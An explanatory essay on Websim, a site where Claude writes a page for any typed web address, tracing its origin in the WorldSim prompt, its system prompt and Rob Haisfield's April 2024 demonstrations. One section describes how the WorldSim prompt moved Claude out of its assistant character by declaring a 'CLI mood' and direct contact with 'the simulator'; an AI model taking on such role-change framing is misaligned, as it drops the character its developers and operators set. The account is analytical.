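# Rob Haisfield on websim.ai: a simulated internet written by a language model

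## What is Websim, and where did it come from?

Websim is a website that opened at websim.ai in spring 2024. It presents a browser inside the user's browser. The user types in a real or invented web address, and a language model (software that produces text by predicting how a given text would continue) writes the page that might be there. When the user clicks a link on that page, the model writes the linked page too, and together these pages form a simulated internet. Rob Haisfield, a product designer, and Sean Lee, who had built prototyping tools at Google, made the first version in March 2024.

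Haisfield described the premise a month later in a talk included in the Latent Space podcast episode *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024): "there's no 404s, everything exists." A 404 is the error code that a web server returns when it has no page at the requested address. Websim doesn't need one because it can show a page without finding an existing one.

Early users found Websim easy to use, though they had trouble classifying it. Starholder's essay *20 Minutes into the Future with Websim*, from late April 2024, describes logging in with a Google account, clicking on the address bar of the inner browser, and typing either a made-up address or an ordinary sentence. The essayist pasted in the unfinished essay and got back a page that looked much like the one it later appeared on. In *I spent an evening on a fictitious web*, Paul Kinlan, who leads developer relations for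 Google's Chrome browser, recounts starting with his own site and going on to a copy of a time-zone tool, a rotating globe of city populations, and a page for a trip to Hokkaido. He noticed that this web has no unregistered domains, so nobody has to buy a name before putting something there.

Forms worked similarly. When a user submitted one, Websim intercepted it and the model wrote a reply. Latent Space's host watched a demonstration in which somebody "logged in" to Elon Musk's Gmail account and browsed the inbox. The model had made up both the login and the emails. In most uses of a language model, such invented output would count as hallucination and engineers would try to remove it, but Websim offers it as the product.

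### Models, prompts and pages

A language model takes some text, predicts a likely next fragment, adds it, and repeats. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, a large set of numbers. A model fresh from training on a large amount of text is called a base model, and it has no fixed style of its own. In a demonstration recorded in Latent Space's machine transcript *This World Does Not Exist*, Karan Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research explained that a base model given a batch of tweets will probably produce more tweets, and one given forum posts will produce more forum posts.

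Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude start out as base models. Their developers then train them further to answer consistently as one helpful character, and add markers to the text to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model is still continuing a text, but the text is now a dialogue.

The system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator places before anything the user types. The context is all the text available to the model when it writes, including the system prompt and whatever came before, such as earlier addresses and pages on Websim. Anything outside the context can affect the next page only through what the model learned in training.

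Websim's users play with every part of a web address. In the invented address maps.museum.example/octopus/tools?year=2035, the domain, museum.example, names the site, and "maps" is a subdomain, a division of that site. The path, /octopus/tools, points to a place within it. After the question mark comes a URL parameter, year=2035, which consists of a name and a value. On the ordinary web, a parameter does something only if a programmer has written code to handle it.

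The page that comes back is normally a mixture of three kinds of code. HTML holds the content and its structure, CSS sets the colours, fonts and layout, and scripts, usually written in JavaScript, respond when the user clicks or types. All three are plain text, so a model that can only write text can still write a page with working buttons, which the user's browser then displays and runs.

### WorldSim

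Websim came directly from WorldSim, a prompt by Malhotra that made Claude 3 act as a command line to an imagined world. A command line is the older way of operating a computer, by typing instructions instead of clicking icons. Chatbots had imitated command lines before. Latent Space points to Jonas Degrave's *Building A Virtual Machine Inside ChatGPT*, from soon after ChatGPT's release, and to the earlier AI Dungeon, a text game in which GPT-2 acted as the dungeon master. Malhotra contributed a way to make Claude 3 imitate a command line and a theory of why it worked.

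The theory is that "the assistant isn't the weights." On this view, the helpful character is one of many things the model can produce, and further training has made it the usual one. Malhotra saw a hint of this idea in Claude 3's system prompt, which Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, published with a commentary in early March 2024. Willison (2024) praised this openness in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*. The prompt refers to the assistant in the third person. According to The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots*, it opens with "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic." Malhotra took this wording to mean that the instructions address a character and that the model as a whole is something larger, which he called the simulator.

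Under the WorldSim prompt, the assistant was "in a CLI mood" (command-line interface), the human was now dealing with the simulator directly, and capital letters, punctuation and even meaning were optional. Malhotra then wrapped each entry in tags that Claude was well trained to recognize and typed the standard command for changing folders. The model replied as a computer would, listing folders for documents, downloads and pictures.

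Claude then produced a folder of "hidden truths" that Malhotra had not asked for. He ignored it and suggested that there should be a folder of companies. Claude produced one containing Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. It listed a classified section in Anthropic's folder, where Malhotra found a program called a world simulator. He ran it and got a welcome message with a list of commands for creating, setting and destroying things, which he used to create a universe and then Twitter. He had not said when Twitter should begin, so Claude started it along with the universe, 4.5 billion years before the first tweet.

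This is a convincing demonstration of imitation. A few lines in the right format moved a chat model far from its usual voice, and what it invented was coherent. The theory about a simulator underneath is less certain, and Malhotra himself hedged it when he spoke of interacting with the simulator directly, "or at least what I like to consider directly." Even the unrequested folder has a more ordinary explanation, because the prompt contained a line about the terminal letting truths speak through, and a model that continues text could easily turn that line into a folder of hidden truths. Whether or not the theory is right, Websim needs only the practical finding that a model will keep imitating a piece of software if the text it is given looks like the output of one.

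Malhotra told the audience not to expect the numbers in a simulation to be right. He suggested that feeding in real data, such as market figures for a simulated fashion focus group, would constrain the results, but he offered no test of this. He said people who ran their own version would probably get quite different commands, so he published the whole opening exchange along with the prompt. With that exchange in the context, a new user starts from the same imagined program.

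### From a command line to a browser

Haisfield said Malhotra's first demonstration showed him the "spellcraft side of prompt engineering." Malhotra also introduced him to Lee at a hackathon, a short event where programmers build something from scratch. Their idea was to simulate a world "within a browser instead of a CLI." The change mattered because a browser runs the code it receives, while a command-line interface can only print characters.

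The event was the Mistral AI hackathon in San Francisco. *Week of March 18th*, a newsletter from the co-organiser Cerebral Valley, announced it for 23 and 24 March 2024. Mistral, a French AI company, gave entrants access to its models and asked for projects about creativity and AI, with more than $10,000 in cash and credits for the winners. By late April Websim was running on Claude.

Accounts differ on how long the first version took. Latent Space calls it a "one day hackathon project" and says it should have won, so presumably it did not. *20 Minutes into the Future with Websim* says Haisfield and Lee built it in a weekend. The hackathon lasted two days, and the pair, who met there, may have done most of the work on one of them, so the difference is probably just loose wording. Latent Space dates the introduction of WorldSim to the end of March, when the hackathon was over or nearly over,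 so Haisfield must have seen an early showing. Websim existed within three weeks of 4 March, the date on Claude 3's published system prompt.

South Park Commons, a start-up community and investment fund, lists Max Bittker as a third founder alongside Lee and Haisfield in its company profile, *Websim*. The accounts of the hackathon mention only Lee and Haisfield, which suggests that Bittker joined afterwards. His background suits the project. On his personal site he describes Sandspiel, a browser drawing game that simulates falling particles and has more than 800,000 artworks uploaded by players.

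### Haisfield before Websim

Haisfield had worked as a consultant on behavioral product design, which uses psychology to shape how people adopt and use software, and on gamification, which uses methods from games for the same purpose. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *User Engagement and Expert Intuition* (2021), he described a part of this work that is relevant to Websim, a distinction between three ways of looking for information. In focused search, people know what they want and where to find it, and a search bar works well for them. In exploratory search, they know roughly what they want but not where it is. In exploratory browsing, they want nothing in particular and are getting to know what is there.

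An address bar is normally an instrument for people who know where they are going. Websim turned it into one for people who don't.

In the same interview, Haisfield said that users of very capable software suffer "failures of imagination," because even someone who has learned every feature cannot think of all the uses. His remedy was continuous onboarding, teaching that carries on long after the first tutorial, and he thought that other users were often the best teachers. He compared such software to Minecraft, a building game with no set goal, which players often learn from an older sibling. Websim would have this problem in an extreme form, since its address bar accepts anything and gives a newcomer very little to go on. In keeping with his view of users as teachers, Haisfield's talk on Websim opened with a beginner's guide by one of its users.

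He also liked wandering through linked text. The notes to *Robert Haisfield* (2020), an interview published by Chella, quote him as saying of hypertext, "I love getting lost." In The Informed Life's *Rob Haisfield on Roam*, from the same summer, he described the note-taking program Roam, which connects notes by links, as a "tool for thought." These interests match Websim well, which suggests they fed into it, but the inspiration he named on stage was WorldSim.

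### The April 2024 talk

Most of what Haisfield has said about the early Websim comes from a talk he gave in April 2024 at a "Hyperstition Hack Night" at AGI House, a venue for AI events in San Francisco. (Hyperstitions are fictions that help to make themselves real.) Latent Space billed it as the first talk anywhere on Websim. Haisfield presented from inside Websim, using slides it had generated, and invited the audience to build things while he spoke.

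The talk is available in two versions. The podcast version runs about eleven minutes, and the podcast's presenter explains that more than half of the talk had to be cut because so much of it was visual. The uncut video of the same part of the evening runs about thirty-five minutes. It includes several of the most informative moments missing from the podcast, such as a search button failing to work and Haisfield switching between larger and smaller versions of Claude.

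Software produced the transcripts and got several names wrong. Haisfield became "Heisfield," Nous became "Noose," Claude became "Cloud," and the writer known online as janus became "Janice." A worse problem is that the transcript of the uncut video has no speaker labels, so someone reading quickly could mistake other people's words for Haisfield's. Audience members called out questions and guesses. One of them spent several minutes explaining a particle display he had made, and Ivan Vendrov of the image-generation company Midjourney showed a webcam toy built while Haisfield was speaking. The text then runs without a break into remarks on machine consciousness that the AI researcher Joscha Bach made to the audience.

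The podcast version does label its speakers, but it attributes a few audience remarks to Haisfield. Crediting a line to him is safest when the label fits what is said, or when the speaker is clearly running the demonstration or recalling how he and Lee built the product.

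## How does a web address become a page?

Websim sends the whole address, such as maps.museum.example/octopus/tools?year=2035, to the model as text, instead of looking up the domain as an ordinary browser would.

### One request from start to finish

In *Current prompts for WebSim (as of July 13, 2024)*, hourianto (2024), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, recorded the order in which Websim sent text to the model that summer. Websim sent the system prompt first, then a request for websim.ai in the same form as a user's request, then the full code of its home page in the place where the model's reply would normally go. Last, it sent the address the user had actually typed, labeled as a GET request, the ordinary kind a browser makes to fetch a page.

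The model hadn't written that home page, but its position made it look like an earlier reply. This gave the model a pattern to continue, with an address followed by a page of code. Malhotra's published opening exchange served the same purpose in WorldSim. For a first visit to google.com, hourianto counted 6,814 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the context. The system prompt is only about a thousand words long, so the home page must have taken up most of the context.

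The model then writes a complete HTML document, and the user's browser displays it inside Websim's frame. When the user clicks a link on the page, Websim sends the link's address to the model as the next request. The context also includes the first address and page, so the model can make the second page consistent with them.

Long pages sometimes break off because a model can write only a limited amount in one reply. Typing !continue into the address bar gets the rest. *WebSim Setup and Usage Guide*, made by a user, lists a black screen and buttons that don't work as signs of an unfinished page.

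Guides like this one need to be read with care because they are themselves pages on Websim, and *Personal Computation* (2024), a blog post from the product's first weeks, points out that even Websim's documentation is hallucinated. For example, the setup guide lists "No JavaScript Execution" among Websim's limits, but it also recommends HTMX, a JavaScript library, and several pages in Haisfield's talk plainly ran scripts. The guides are most useful where they agree with the talk or the system prompt.

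### What the system prompt asks for

Another GitHub user, tmc, posted an unofficial copy of the system prompt that matches hourianto's July copy almost word for word. One of the few differences looks like a change in the product. In tmc's copy, the model has to draw pictures with CSS, while in the July copy it writes image tags with descriptions that a separate image generator works from. So tmc's copy is probably older.

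The model's main instruction is to treat each address as a window onto a version of the internet where that site exists. It should infer the site's contents and purpose from the "domain name, path, instructions, and any query parameters." There are no rules about what each part means. For the octopus address, the model has to guess that "museum" implies a collection, that "maps" is the museum's map section, and that the path leads to something about octopuses and tools. The year could be the date of an exhibition or of the whole imagined web, and the model might interpret it differently on another run.

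Several other instructions are meant to keep the user moving from page to page. The prompt calls for links "galore," and every link has to be a full address. It forbids "#", which web designers often use as a placeholder when a link has no destination yet. A "#" points to a place on the current page, and as MDN's *What is a URL?* explains, the browser never sends the part after it to the server. Clicking such a link on Websim would therefore give the model nothing to work from, which is probably why the prompt rules it out.

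A full address, by contrast, serves as a prompt. The instructions encourage the model to use subdomains and parameters in its links to reflect what the user seems to want. If the museum page links to museum.example/octopus/tools/shell-hammer?material=coral, the model has already written most of the prompt for the next page, and the user only has to click.

Text that someone types into a form also has to reach the model. A browser can submit a form with GET, which adds the typed words to the address after a question mark, or with POST, which sends them separately. The system prompt specifies GET so that the model will see the user's "free input rather than just a URL" in the next request. *An In-Depth Usage Guide*, another page made by a user, gives the example of a search for time travel ethics, which becomes a request for websim.ai/search?q=time+travel+ethics.

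According to Latent Space's show notes from April 2024, Websim instead intercepted POST requests and responded to them. Websim may have handled both kinds of request or switched from one to the other, or "POST" in the notes may loosely mean any submitted form. In any case, the user's words became part of the next prompt.

The prompt also instructs the model to "maintain continuity" across the simulated internet and to build each site on what came before. An address without parameters can count as a continuation of the same world. The model can only follow this instruction using what is in its context. If an early page names the museum's founder and that page later drops out of the context, the model may well invent a different founder. Later systems such as *Web World Models* (2025) address this by keeping the state of the world in ordinary code and using the model to write the content.

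Users learned to manage the context themselves. WebSim's *Intermediate Guide* explains that browsing history shapes each new page and that the home button clears it. It recommends building up to anything complicated. For instance, someone who immediately asks for a sound-making program with plugins may get a page that looks finished but has sliders where the plugins need buttons, which is hard to fix later. The guide advises generating the plugin pages first, so they are in the context when the model writes the main program. According to *WebSim Setup and Usage Guide*, a later version of Websim let users delete pages from the context, pin them there, or drag in bookmarked ones.

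### Haisfield's OpenRouter page

In the April talk, Haisfield built an address piece by piece. OpenRouter is a service that gives programmers access to many companies' language models through a single connection. Its people had posted their website, and he decided to make another version of it. He put OpenRouter's name in the address bar and pasted the slogan from the top of the real site. This gave the model a subject and a sentence about it but didn't specify the design.

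Then he added parameters. He used one to request a dramatic change of theme and another to request hover effects, which make parts of a page react when the pointer passes over them. A third turned the page's components into links, because he wanted to click on them, and a fourth made the page scroll. Finally he set year=2035 and got a page of what he took to be the models OpenRouter would offer that year.

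Nobody had written code to handle these parameters, as someone would have to on an ordinary website. The model interprets a parameter's name as English, and "hover effects" works because it describes something the model can write.

The parameters had different consequences, though. The model could add hover effects with a few lines of CSS, and they would work for as long as the page was open. Making the components into links gave the user new prompts to click on. The year parameter changed what the page was about, and because the page stayed in the context, it could affect later pages too.

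During the talk, the group decided to ask Websim for a news report on the top ten demos of that evening, and someone asked whether to set the year back first. Another speaker in Latent Space's uncut recording thought the result would be funnier with the 2035 page as background than with the home page. They kept the 2035 page, and the model generated a report on projects including an "Omnipedia," a sentient city and a Noospheric Navigator, a tool for exploring the "global mind."

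### Bad syntax and plain English

Haisfield told the audience that they didn't need to get the syntax right, because "Claude's smart enough to figure it out." An ordinary browser splits an address into parts by fixed rules, so a misplaced character can lead to the wrong page or to none. Websim's model gets the address as text and only has to produce a page that plausibly fits it. The model was trained on many addresses, including badly typed ones. A speaker at the event, apparently Haisfield, suggested adding "tone it down a notch" to an address and said it would work with or without "equals true" after it.

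Whole sentences work for the same reason. hourianto found that WebSim labelled ordinary text "eval," a programmer's term for running a piece of code, and labelled addresses "GET." But hourianto thought these labels had no strict format, since Claude could understand the request anyway. According to WebSim's *How to Use WebSim for Beginners*, the system made up an address for a plain description, so the user still ended up at a place on the simulated internet.

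Haisfield's reason for using addresses was that an address "ups the immersion for Claude sometimes." He didn't elaborate. The most straightforward reading is that an address looks like something sent to a web server, so a page is the natural continuation, whereas a sentence such as "make me a page about octopus tools" looks like a request to a chat assistant and could naturally be followed by a reply in the assistant's usual voice.

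This is plausible, but Haisfield offered no comparison of the two, and he qualified the claim with "sometimes." *20 Minutes into the Future with Websim* reports that both worked equally well, but that it was more fun to invent addresses and see how the model interpreted them. The system prompt probably narrows any gap, since it already asks for HTML whatever the user types. Addresses do have the practical advantage that the user can change one part and leave the rest alone, as Haisfield did with the year.

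### The search box that didn't search

Once the model has finished a page, the browser can handle some interactions without it. For example, if the page contains a slider and a working script, the browser can respond immediately each time the user moves the slider. The model has to generate a new page when the user clicks a link to one that doesn't exist yet.

Websim didn't run scripts at first. Haisfield remembered a video synthesizer that appeared soon after he and Lee "added script tags execution." He said that part of Websim's magic was the much greater range of expression it gave to language models. With scripts, the models could make things to use as well as pages to read. Scripts made possible a page of live news headlines and the drawing tools in users' versions of the design program Figma. The system prompt instructs the model to leave scripts out unless the user requests them, and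 to write simple, working code instead of placeholder comments. Leaving scripts out by default is sensible because less can go wrong on a page of text and links.

Haisfield's visit to the Noospheric Navigator showed the difference between a page's own script and a new page from the model. The site had a box for entering a concept to explore. He typed "abstraction" and the gibberish word "eigenstruction." The page displayed a message that it was searching for them, but no results came. "Sometimes it's not as good at this," he said, adding that it normally would have worked.

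The model had written a search box and a message for it to display, but apparently no code that could produce an answer. Such code would have been hard to write, because a script can only use what is in the page or what it can fetch from elsewhere, and nobody had written an entry on eigenstruction.

Haisfield suggested either turning the button into a proper form element or asking Websim to "make search in URL." Either change would send the search terms to the model in a new request. He put the two words into the address, and the next page described a region of the global mind with linked nodes for category theory, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and strange loops. Something on the new page still didn't work properly, and he said he could keep iterating.

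When the search is in the address, the user has to wait while the model writes a whole new page, which may not keep everything from the old one. By July 2024, Websim pages could avoid this. A page's script could send a request to an invented address on the server, such as /api/llm_chat, and a model would write only the data the page needed. According to hourianto, the server gave the model the page's code along with the request, so that the model could answer in the form the script needed, and then passed the answer back to the page. A search box built this way could have looked up eigenstruction without leaving the page.

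Users could also right-click on part of a page and describe a change. Websim had numbered the page's elements, and the model returned only the ones that needed replacing.

### Choosing a model

At the time of the talk, Websim offered three Claude 3 models: Haiku (the smallest and fastest), Sonnet, and Opus (the largest). Haisfield used Opus to invent the list of top ten demos, then switched to Haiku to add a link to each item, because the content was already there and Haiku was much faster. He also specified "no video" because the model might otherwise embed a YouTube video, which he said would "definitely be a rickroll" (a prank that sends people to a Rick Astley song).

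Haisfield chose Sonnet for the repaired search page because he thought people underrated it. He said the writer janus had used it for a day or two without realizing that it wasn't Opus. As a rule, though, he thought Opus could "handle much more complexity." He based these views on a few weeks of use, without side-by-side tests. According to BGR's *Mind-Blowing AI Instantly Makes Artificial Web Pages From Anything You Type*, the default by June 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and users could switch to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The system prompt that hourianto copied in July still addressed the model as Opus.

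Haisfield preferred to leave style to the model. An early system prompt included an instruction about modern CSS, but the team removed it after "finding it just a little too limiting for Claude," which often chose modern CSS without being told. The instruction must have been fairly narrow, because the July copy still includes a request for "expressive CSS" and animations. Haisfield thought that much of the real web looked the same and that Claude was, in a sense, more creative than the average web designer, though he immediately added, "I didn't say that."

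### Refreshing, sharing and downloading

Websim's refresh button makes the model write the page again, and the new version can be completely different. While the audience was looking at the top ten demos, someone pointed out that reloading the page would produce another ten, and Haisfield marked it as a favorite to save it.

The variation arises because the model picks each fragment of text partly by chance. It calculates a probability for every possible next fragment and then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. hourianto reports that Websim set this to 1 for Claude, so the model draws fragments in proportion to their calculated probabilities. A different choice early in the page can lead to a different layout, headings and links.

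This makes an invented address useless for showing a page to a friend. The friend's model would draw different fragments and would probably start from a different browsing history. Haisfield warned the audience that anyone who typed his address into their own account would get "something entirely new." Websim therefore gave each page a second address, in the user's real browser, with an identifier after /c/. That address opens the saved page, like an ordinary web link. It also let other users remix the page by changing it with further prompts.

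Soon after the repaired search page appeared, an audience member asked how to get the Noospheric Navigator out of Websim and use it elsewhere. Haisfield pointed to a button that downloads the page's HTML. The download would keep the graph and everything else written into the page, but links to other generated pages would lead to 404s because there would be no model to write those pages. Somebody said there was a "homunculus" behind each click. The questioner wanted to keep it, and Haisfield said they were working on that.

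## What did Haisfield show, and what did the examples prove?

Haisfield mostly showed pages he already knew were good. He had given Websim a list of links to what he called "awesome use cases" and told it to put them on his slides. Each page proves that Websim could produce it at least once. Finding a failure rate would require trying the same prompts many times and counting the pages that worked. Haisfield offered no such count and no study of users.

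Websim also generated a few pages while the audience watched, including the 2035 version of OpenRouter, the list of top ten demos and the Noospheric Navigator. These pages are a fairer sample of its output, but there are too few to estimate how often it fails. The clearest failure was the Navigator's search box, which had to respond to something a visitor typed.

An outsider's experience suggests that the range was wide. In one evening, Kinlan played simple games, "even got on a plane," and worked with his wife on a site about the beauty of North Wales for a Japanese audience. He was amazed that whole games and apps functioned. He said he hadn't quite understood Websim when he first saw it a couple of weeks earlier, and warned that its interface takes a little while to learn. He didn't say how many of his attempts failed.

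### An encyclopedia for octopuses

One of Haisfield's first experiments was a Wikipedia from a universe where octopuses were sapient and humans weren't. He wanted to know what octopus-computer interaction would look like, since octopuses "have totally different tools than we do." In Latent Space's uncut transcript, he seems to tell this story while waiting for the OpenRouter page to load, so the audience probably didn't see the octopus Wikipedia.

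He added a parameter for a table view and got a list of octopus techniques arranged in columns. Then he added secrets=revealed, and the page went "a little wacky." The styling shifted and new text appeared, sometimes in the same color as the background, so a reader would have to hunt for it. He made a game of alternating between normal pages and their secret versions, sometimes playing with someone else.

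With the table view, Haisfield only requested the material in another layout. The secrets parameter was a request for more fiction, and the model could base the secrets on the normal page, which was still in its context. The camouflaged text is the most interesting detail because the model used the web page to hide a secret instead of simply stating it, as a chatbot might. Haisfield doesn't seem to have asked it to hide anything.

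He didn't say whether the octopus world was consistent. An invented encyclopedia can't get its facts wrong in the usual sense, so the obvious test is whether the tenth page agrees with the first, but he described none of the techniques or secrets in enough detail to check. He called the game "a pretty enjoyable little rabbit hole," and enjoyment is a fair standard for a game. The format has had successors, such as Halupedia, a 2026 site whose invented entries don't exist until someone clicks on them, according to Gadget Review's *AI Wikipedia Clone Generates Hallucinations On Demand*.

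### Slides, fonts and a drawing program

The talk's own slides tested whether Websim could produce working software. Haisfield told Websim to make them with Reveal.js, a code library for browser-based presentations. The page needed the library's address on a content delivery network (CDN), a service that hosts copies of files for other sites to use. Haisfield said the model "hallucinated the correct CDN," but "recalled" would be more accurate, since the address was real. The slides displayed other Websim pages in iframes, which embed one web page inside another.

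The slides worked well enough for Haisfield to give the talk with them, though someone asked him to zoom in and he opened two of the examples in separate tabs, one of them because it would look "a little weird" in its frame. The model had less to get right than the result might suggest, because Reveal.js already contains the code for moving between slides. The model had to connect to that code correctly and fill in the content.

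One slide showed an experiment with "dynamic typography" that Haisfield had made about twenty minutes before arriving. While looking through Figma's community plugins, he thought of giving every word a font that expressed its meaning. He then turned the page into a generator with a place at the bottom to enter any text. He offered to try it later if there was time, but Latent Space's transcript doesn't show him doing so.

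The generator is harder to build because it has to find fonts for words that weren't on the page when the model wrote it. Haisfield didn't explain how it did this, so the demonstration is good evidence for the display but weak evidence for the generator.

The Figma example is more convincing because Haisfield described its failures and then used the result on stage. Dylan Field, Figma's chief executive, had posted his attempt to open Figma inside Websim. Haisfield proposed a small competition to remix it, and a user named Neil, who had been helping the Websim team, developed it over several versions.

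At first the page "couldn't do anything." Neil got it to draw rectangles, but they kept disappearing. He then asked in ordinary language for a working canvas with familiar drawing tools on the left, built with script tags and HTML canvas elements, which are areas of a page that a script can paint on. The final version looked like a Windows 95 program, and Haisfield drew on it and saved the picture as a file.

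Neil's final version was closer to an old paint program than to Figma, which professional designers use to lay out software together. But it was a real program in that a person could put something into it and take something away. The first version was what Joscha Bach, in his interview with Latent Space, called "stub functionality," meaning placeholders for code that nobody has written yet. Bach thought Websim could give people a pretty good web app, "or something that looks like a web app." Neil started with something that only looked like a web app, and his remixes turned it into a real one.

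Neil's skill contributed to the result. He asked for a canvas and script tags by name, so he had some idea of what the broken page lacked. Someone who knew only that the rectangles vanished might have needed more attempts or given up. The example shows that a person with some knowledge of web pages could fix one by describing the change, without writing the code. Figma now lets designers build with Figma Make, which Field discussed in Latent Space's *Taste is your moat*.

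Haisfield gave less evidence for other software. He played a video of a music visualizer that users had made in Websim instead of feeding it audio. He said that adding webVR=true would set up a virtual-reality game, but he thought he had no slide of one. He also mentioned that some people had got speech-to-text working. These reports are plausible, since browsers already provide scripts with tools for sound and graphics, but the audience couldn't see how well any of the software worked.

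### Real headlines on an invented page

Haisfield next opened a word cloud made from the titles of news articles. When he clicked on the words, headlines appeared about a toddler crawling through the White House fence and about intensifying campus protests over Gaza. "These are current things that are happening," he said. Somebody pointed out that this was puzzling, because Claude's knowledge stopped at a fixed date.

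A user Haisfield didn't name had asked for an AJAX request in the page's address and added the parameters RSS=CNN and display=colorful. AJAX lets a script fetch data after a page has loaded, and RSS is a format websites use to publish lists of their latest articles for other programs to read. The model reproduced the address of a working news feed from its training data and wrote a script to fetch it. The headlines went directly from the feed to the page, and Haisfield noted that they weren't in the model's context.

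So the model invented the page, but the news on it came from an outside source. The model needed only the location of a list of that week's events, not any information about the events themselves. Another version of the page used news from several organizations, including the New York Times and NBC.

One of the headlines, though, was about a year old when Haisfield read it out. The toddler squeezed through the fence on 18 April 2023, as the Los Angeles Times' *Littlest intruder* (2023) reported. Claude 3's training data ran to August 2023 and could have included the story, so that headline alone wouldn't prove that the page was fetching anything. The campus protests are much better evidence because they were spreading in April 2024, after that data ends.

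The old headline most likely came from a neglected feed. In *CNN app not updating*, a thread on a forum for owners of a small desktop display, wiuara complained that the device had shown old CNN headlines for almost a month. Someone who investigated found that the app matched the feeds, and a friend at CNN's parent company told them the company had been shutting the feeds down. The thread is undated and the explanation is secondhand, so this is only a probable cause. Nothing on the page showed Haisfield that one of its real headlines was old.

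The links on the page were real too. An address that opened the news site in his browser would make the model write a new page if he clicked the link inside Websim. This could seriously mislead anyone reading the news there, because a genuine headline could lead to an invented article.

A second example was a request for a website showing one image from the top of r/wholesomememes, a Reddit forum for good-natured jokes. Haisfield said the images really came from the forum and that the model had worked out the right address for its top posts, though he didn't know exactly what that address was. Here too, the model supplied the address from memory and the script fetched the images.

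Pages like these work only while the other site allows access to its data. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) quotes Reddit's administrators, who announced that the site would stop supporting RSS feeds on 13 November 2026 and end the remaining public access to its API, the interface through which other programs request data, in March 2027. Whether either change would break this page depends on the address it used. But a saved page can stop working without anyone changing its code, and a model that learned the old address may keep writing it into new pages.

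### Particles, a cat and a webcam

Haisfield introduced another user's work as a "five-dimensional particle interface" and "a completely novel UX" (user experience). Its maker was in the audience and came forward to explain it. He had started with a display of moving particles, meant to let an AI express emotion or have a kind of body. Another user suggested extending it into time, as someone had done with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Stacking each new state of the grid on the last turns the game's history into a solid shape.

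The maker asked Claude to do the same with the particles. On one attempt, Claude drew the time dimension going straight back into the screen, where a viewer couldn't make it out. He had to tinker with it because, he explained, "Claude can't see what I can see as a human." This was a general weakness of the method, because the model wrote code for a picture and a person had to look at it and report what was wrong. For the fifth dimension, he asked for a representation of "really high dimensional space" that people could look at.

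The audience saw an elaborate moving display that responded to controls, although Haisfield said he was nowhere near as good with it as its maker. Whether it showed five dimensions is harder to assess. A flat screen can represent five quantities, for instance by using color and movement as well as position, but nobody at the talk checked the code to see whether the particles followed five independent quantities or just looked complicated. Haisfield's description of the interface as "completely novel" reflected his enthusiasm, since nobody there compared it with earlier particle displays.

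The maker said the display grew out of an idea for a key that would connect the brain to the model's "latent space" (the internal representation a model learns in training), though he didn't know how well founded in physics this was. He also thought he had seen the basketball player LeBron James in the particles shortly before many people were tweeting about him. An audience member asked whether he could replicate it. The maker himself pointed out that LeBron James is a frequent subject on Twitter, and people often see faces in shifting patterns.

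Bach's favorite example was much simpler, a Websim version of This Cat Does Not Exist, a site that shows realistic AI-generated photographs of cats. Claude couldn't produce a photograph, so it wrote code for a vector graphic, an image made of shapes. The page showed a big square with a face in it, beside text describing a hyper-realistic cat. Bach told Latent Space that this was one of the first genuine expressions of AI creativity "that you cannot deny."

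An early copy of Websim's system prompt told the model to draw with CSS, so the choice of shapes may owe more to the instructions than to invention. Bach suggested that the model might have copied the caption almost word for word from similar sites. Even so, a square cat is a recognizable answer to a request the model couldn't fulfill literally.

The best test of the evening was Ivan Vendrov's webcam mirror, because he built it while Haisfield was talking. A friend of Vendrov's had installed an extension to flip his webcam picture, on the theory that left-right reversal in video calls makes some emotions harder to recognize. Vendrov had Websim make a page that flipped the picture, then asked for the two views side by side, and then for a four-by-four grid with mode=funhouse and insanity=9000. The page displayed a warning that webcam flipping "may cause existential crisis" and an invitation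 to begin the madness.

Haisfield was impressed that the page "kept all the functionality" through these changes. He was right to single this out, since each request made the model revise a working program, and the live camera picture would have shown at once if something had broken. Vendrov had worked at Anthropic before Midjourney, so he was hardly a typical beginner, and the organizers presumably called on him because his page had turned out well. In the interview with Bach, Latent Space's host recalled the demonstration as a "face swap app," but Vendrov had described flipping and distorting a face, not swapping it for another.

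## Is a generated internet a new kind of interface?

Vendrov's webcam mirror had a generative interface, meaning a screen that a model writes for the user at the moment of use. In April 2024, Haisfield argued for such interfaces mostly in asides between demonstrations, without presenting a theory of them. Some parts of his argument are stronger than others.

### Haisfield's case

He said Websim gives language models "far greater tools for expression." A chatbot can describe a city's rents in a paragraph, but a model writing a web page can draw a map of them with a slider for the year. Pages can also use the device's hardware. In Latent Space's uncut recording, one person mentions seeing a Websim page request access to the motion sensor, and another remembers a radar simulator that requested his location.

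Haisfield was right about the range, since a web page can hold any text a chatbot could write and much else. But the same tools make invented facts look more credible. *The Web of Babel* (2026), a blog post introducing another browser that generates a page for any address, describes a generated BBC News page for 18 June 1815, the day of the Battle of Waterloo. Its weather panel showed heavy rain, which some people think helped to defeat Napoleon.

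Nobody would take that for a real BBC page, but the post says a generated Elon Musk page on X is hard to tell from the real one. Its explanation is that the model stays close to what it learned when the address is well known and invents more when it is obscure. Both kinds of page can look equally polished, so a reader can't judge from the design how much is true.

Haisfield also claimed that a user could type anything, because Websim "just figures out how to match that intention." He once entered absolute.chaos.unfurled/pandorasbox and got a page with a question about whether he was ready to open the box and a second button labeled "initiate reality meltdown." When he added ooh=1 and glitch=true, a strange animated image appeared in the background. These examples are a weak test of his claim, because almost any strange page would have matched the request. Neil's drawing program was a harder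 test, because he knew what it ought to do, and it took him several versions to get there.

Haisfield disliked how similar websites had become, and he said the team didn't "limit it too heavily to the idea of a website." But models also tend to repeat certain choices. Someone at the talk remarked that Claude used Three.js, a code library for 3D graphics, a lot. Uniform design is also useful, because someone who has used one online shop can usually find the basket in the next. A layout that changes on every reload makes people learn it again, which can be part of the fun in a game but would be maddening in a tax form.

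His claim about users has the best support. He said the team had been "shocked" by what people were getting to work, and users made several of the best pages in the talk. In a podcast interview, he and Lee also discussed fostering the Websim community as a "social creativity engine," a phrase that fits the practice of remixing. Kinlan, an outside observer, saw something similar. Websim reminded him of discovering blogs and wandering from site to site, and he called it "the Web's Roblox," after the platform where users make games for one another.

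This part of the case depends on Websim's saved pages, though, since nobody can build on a page that changes on reload.

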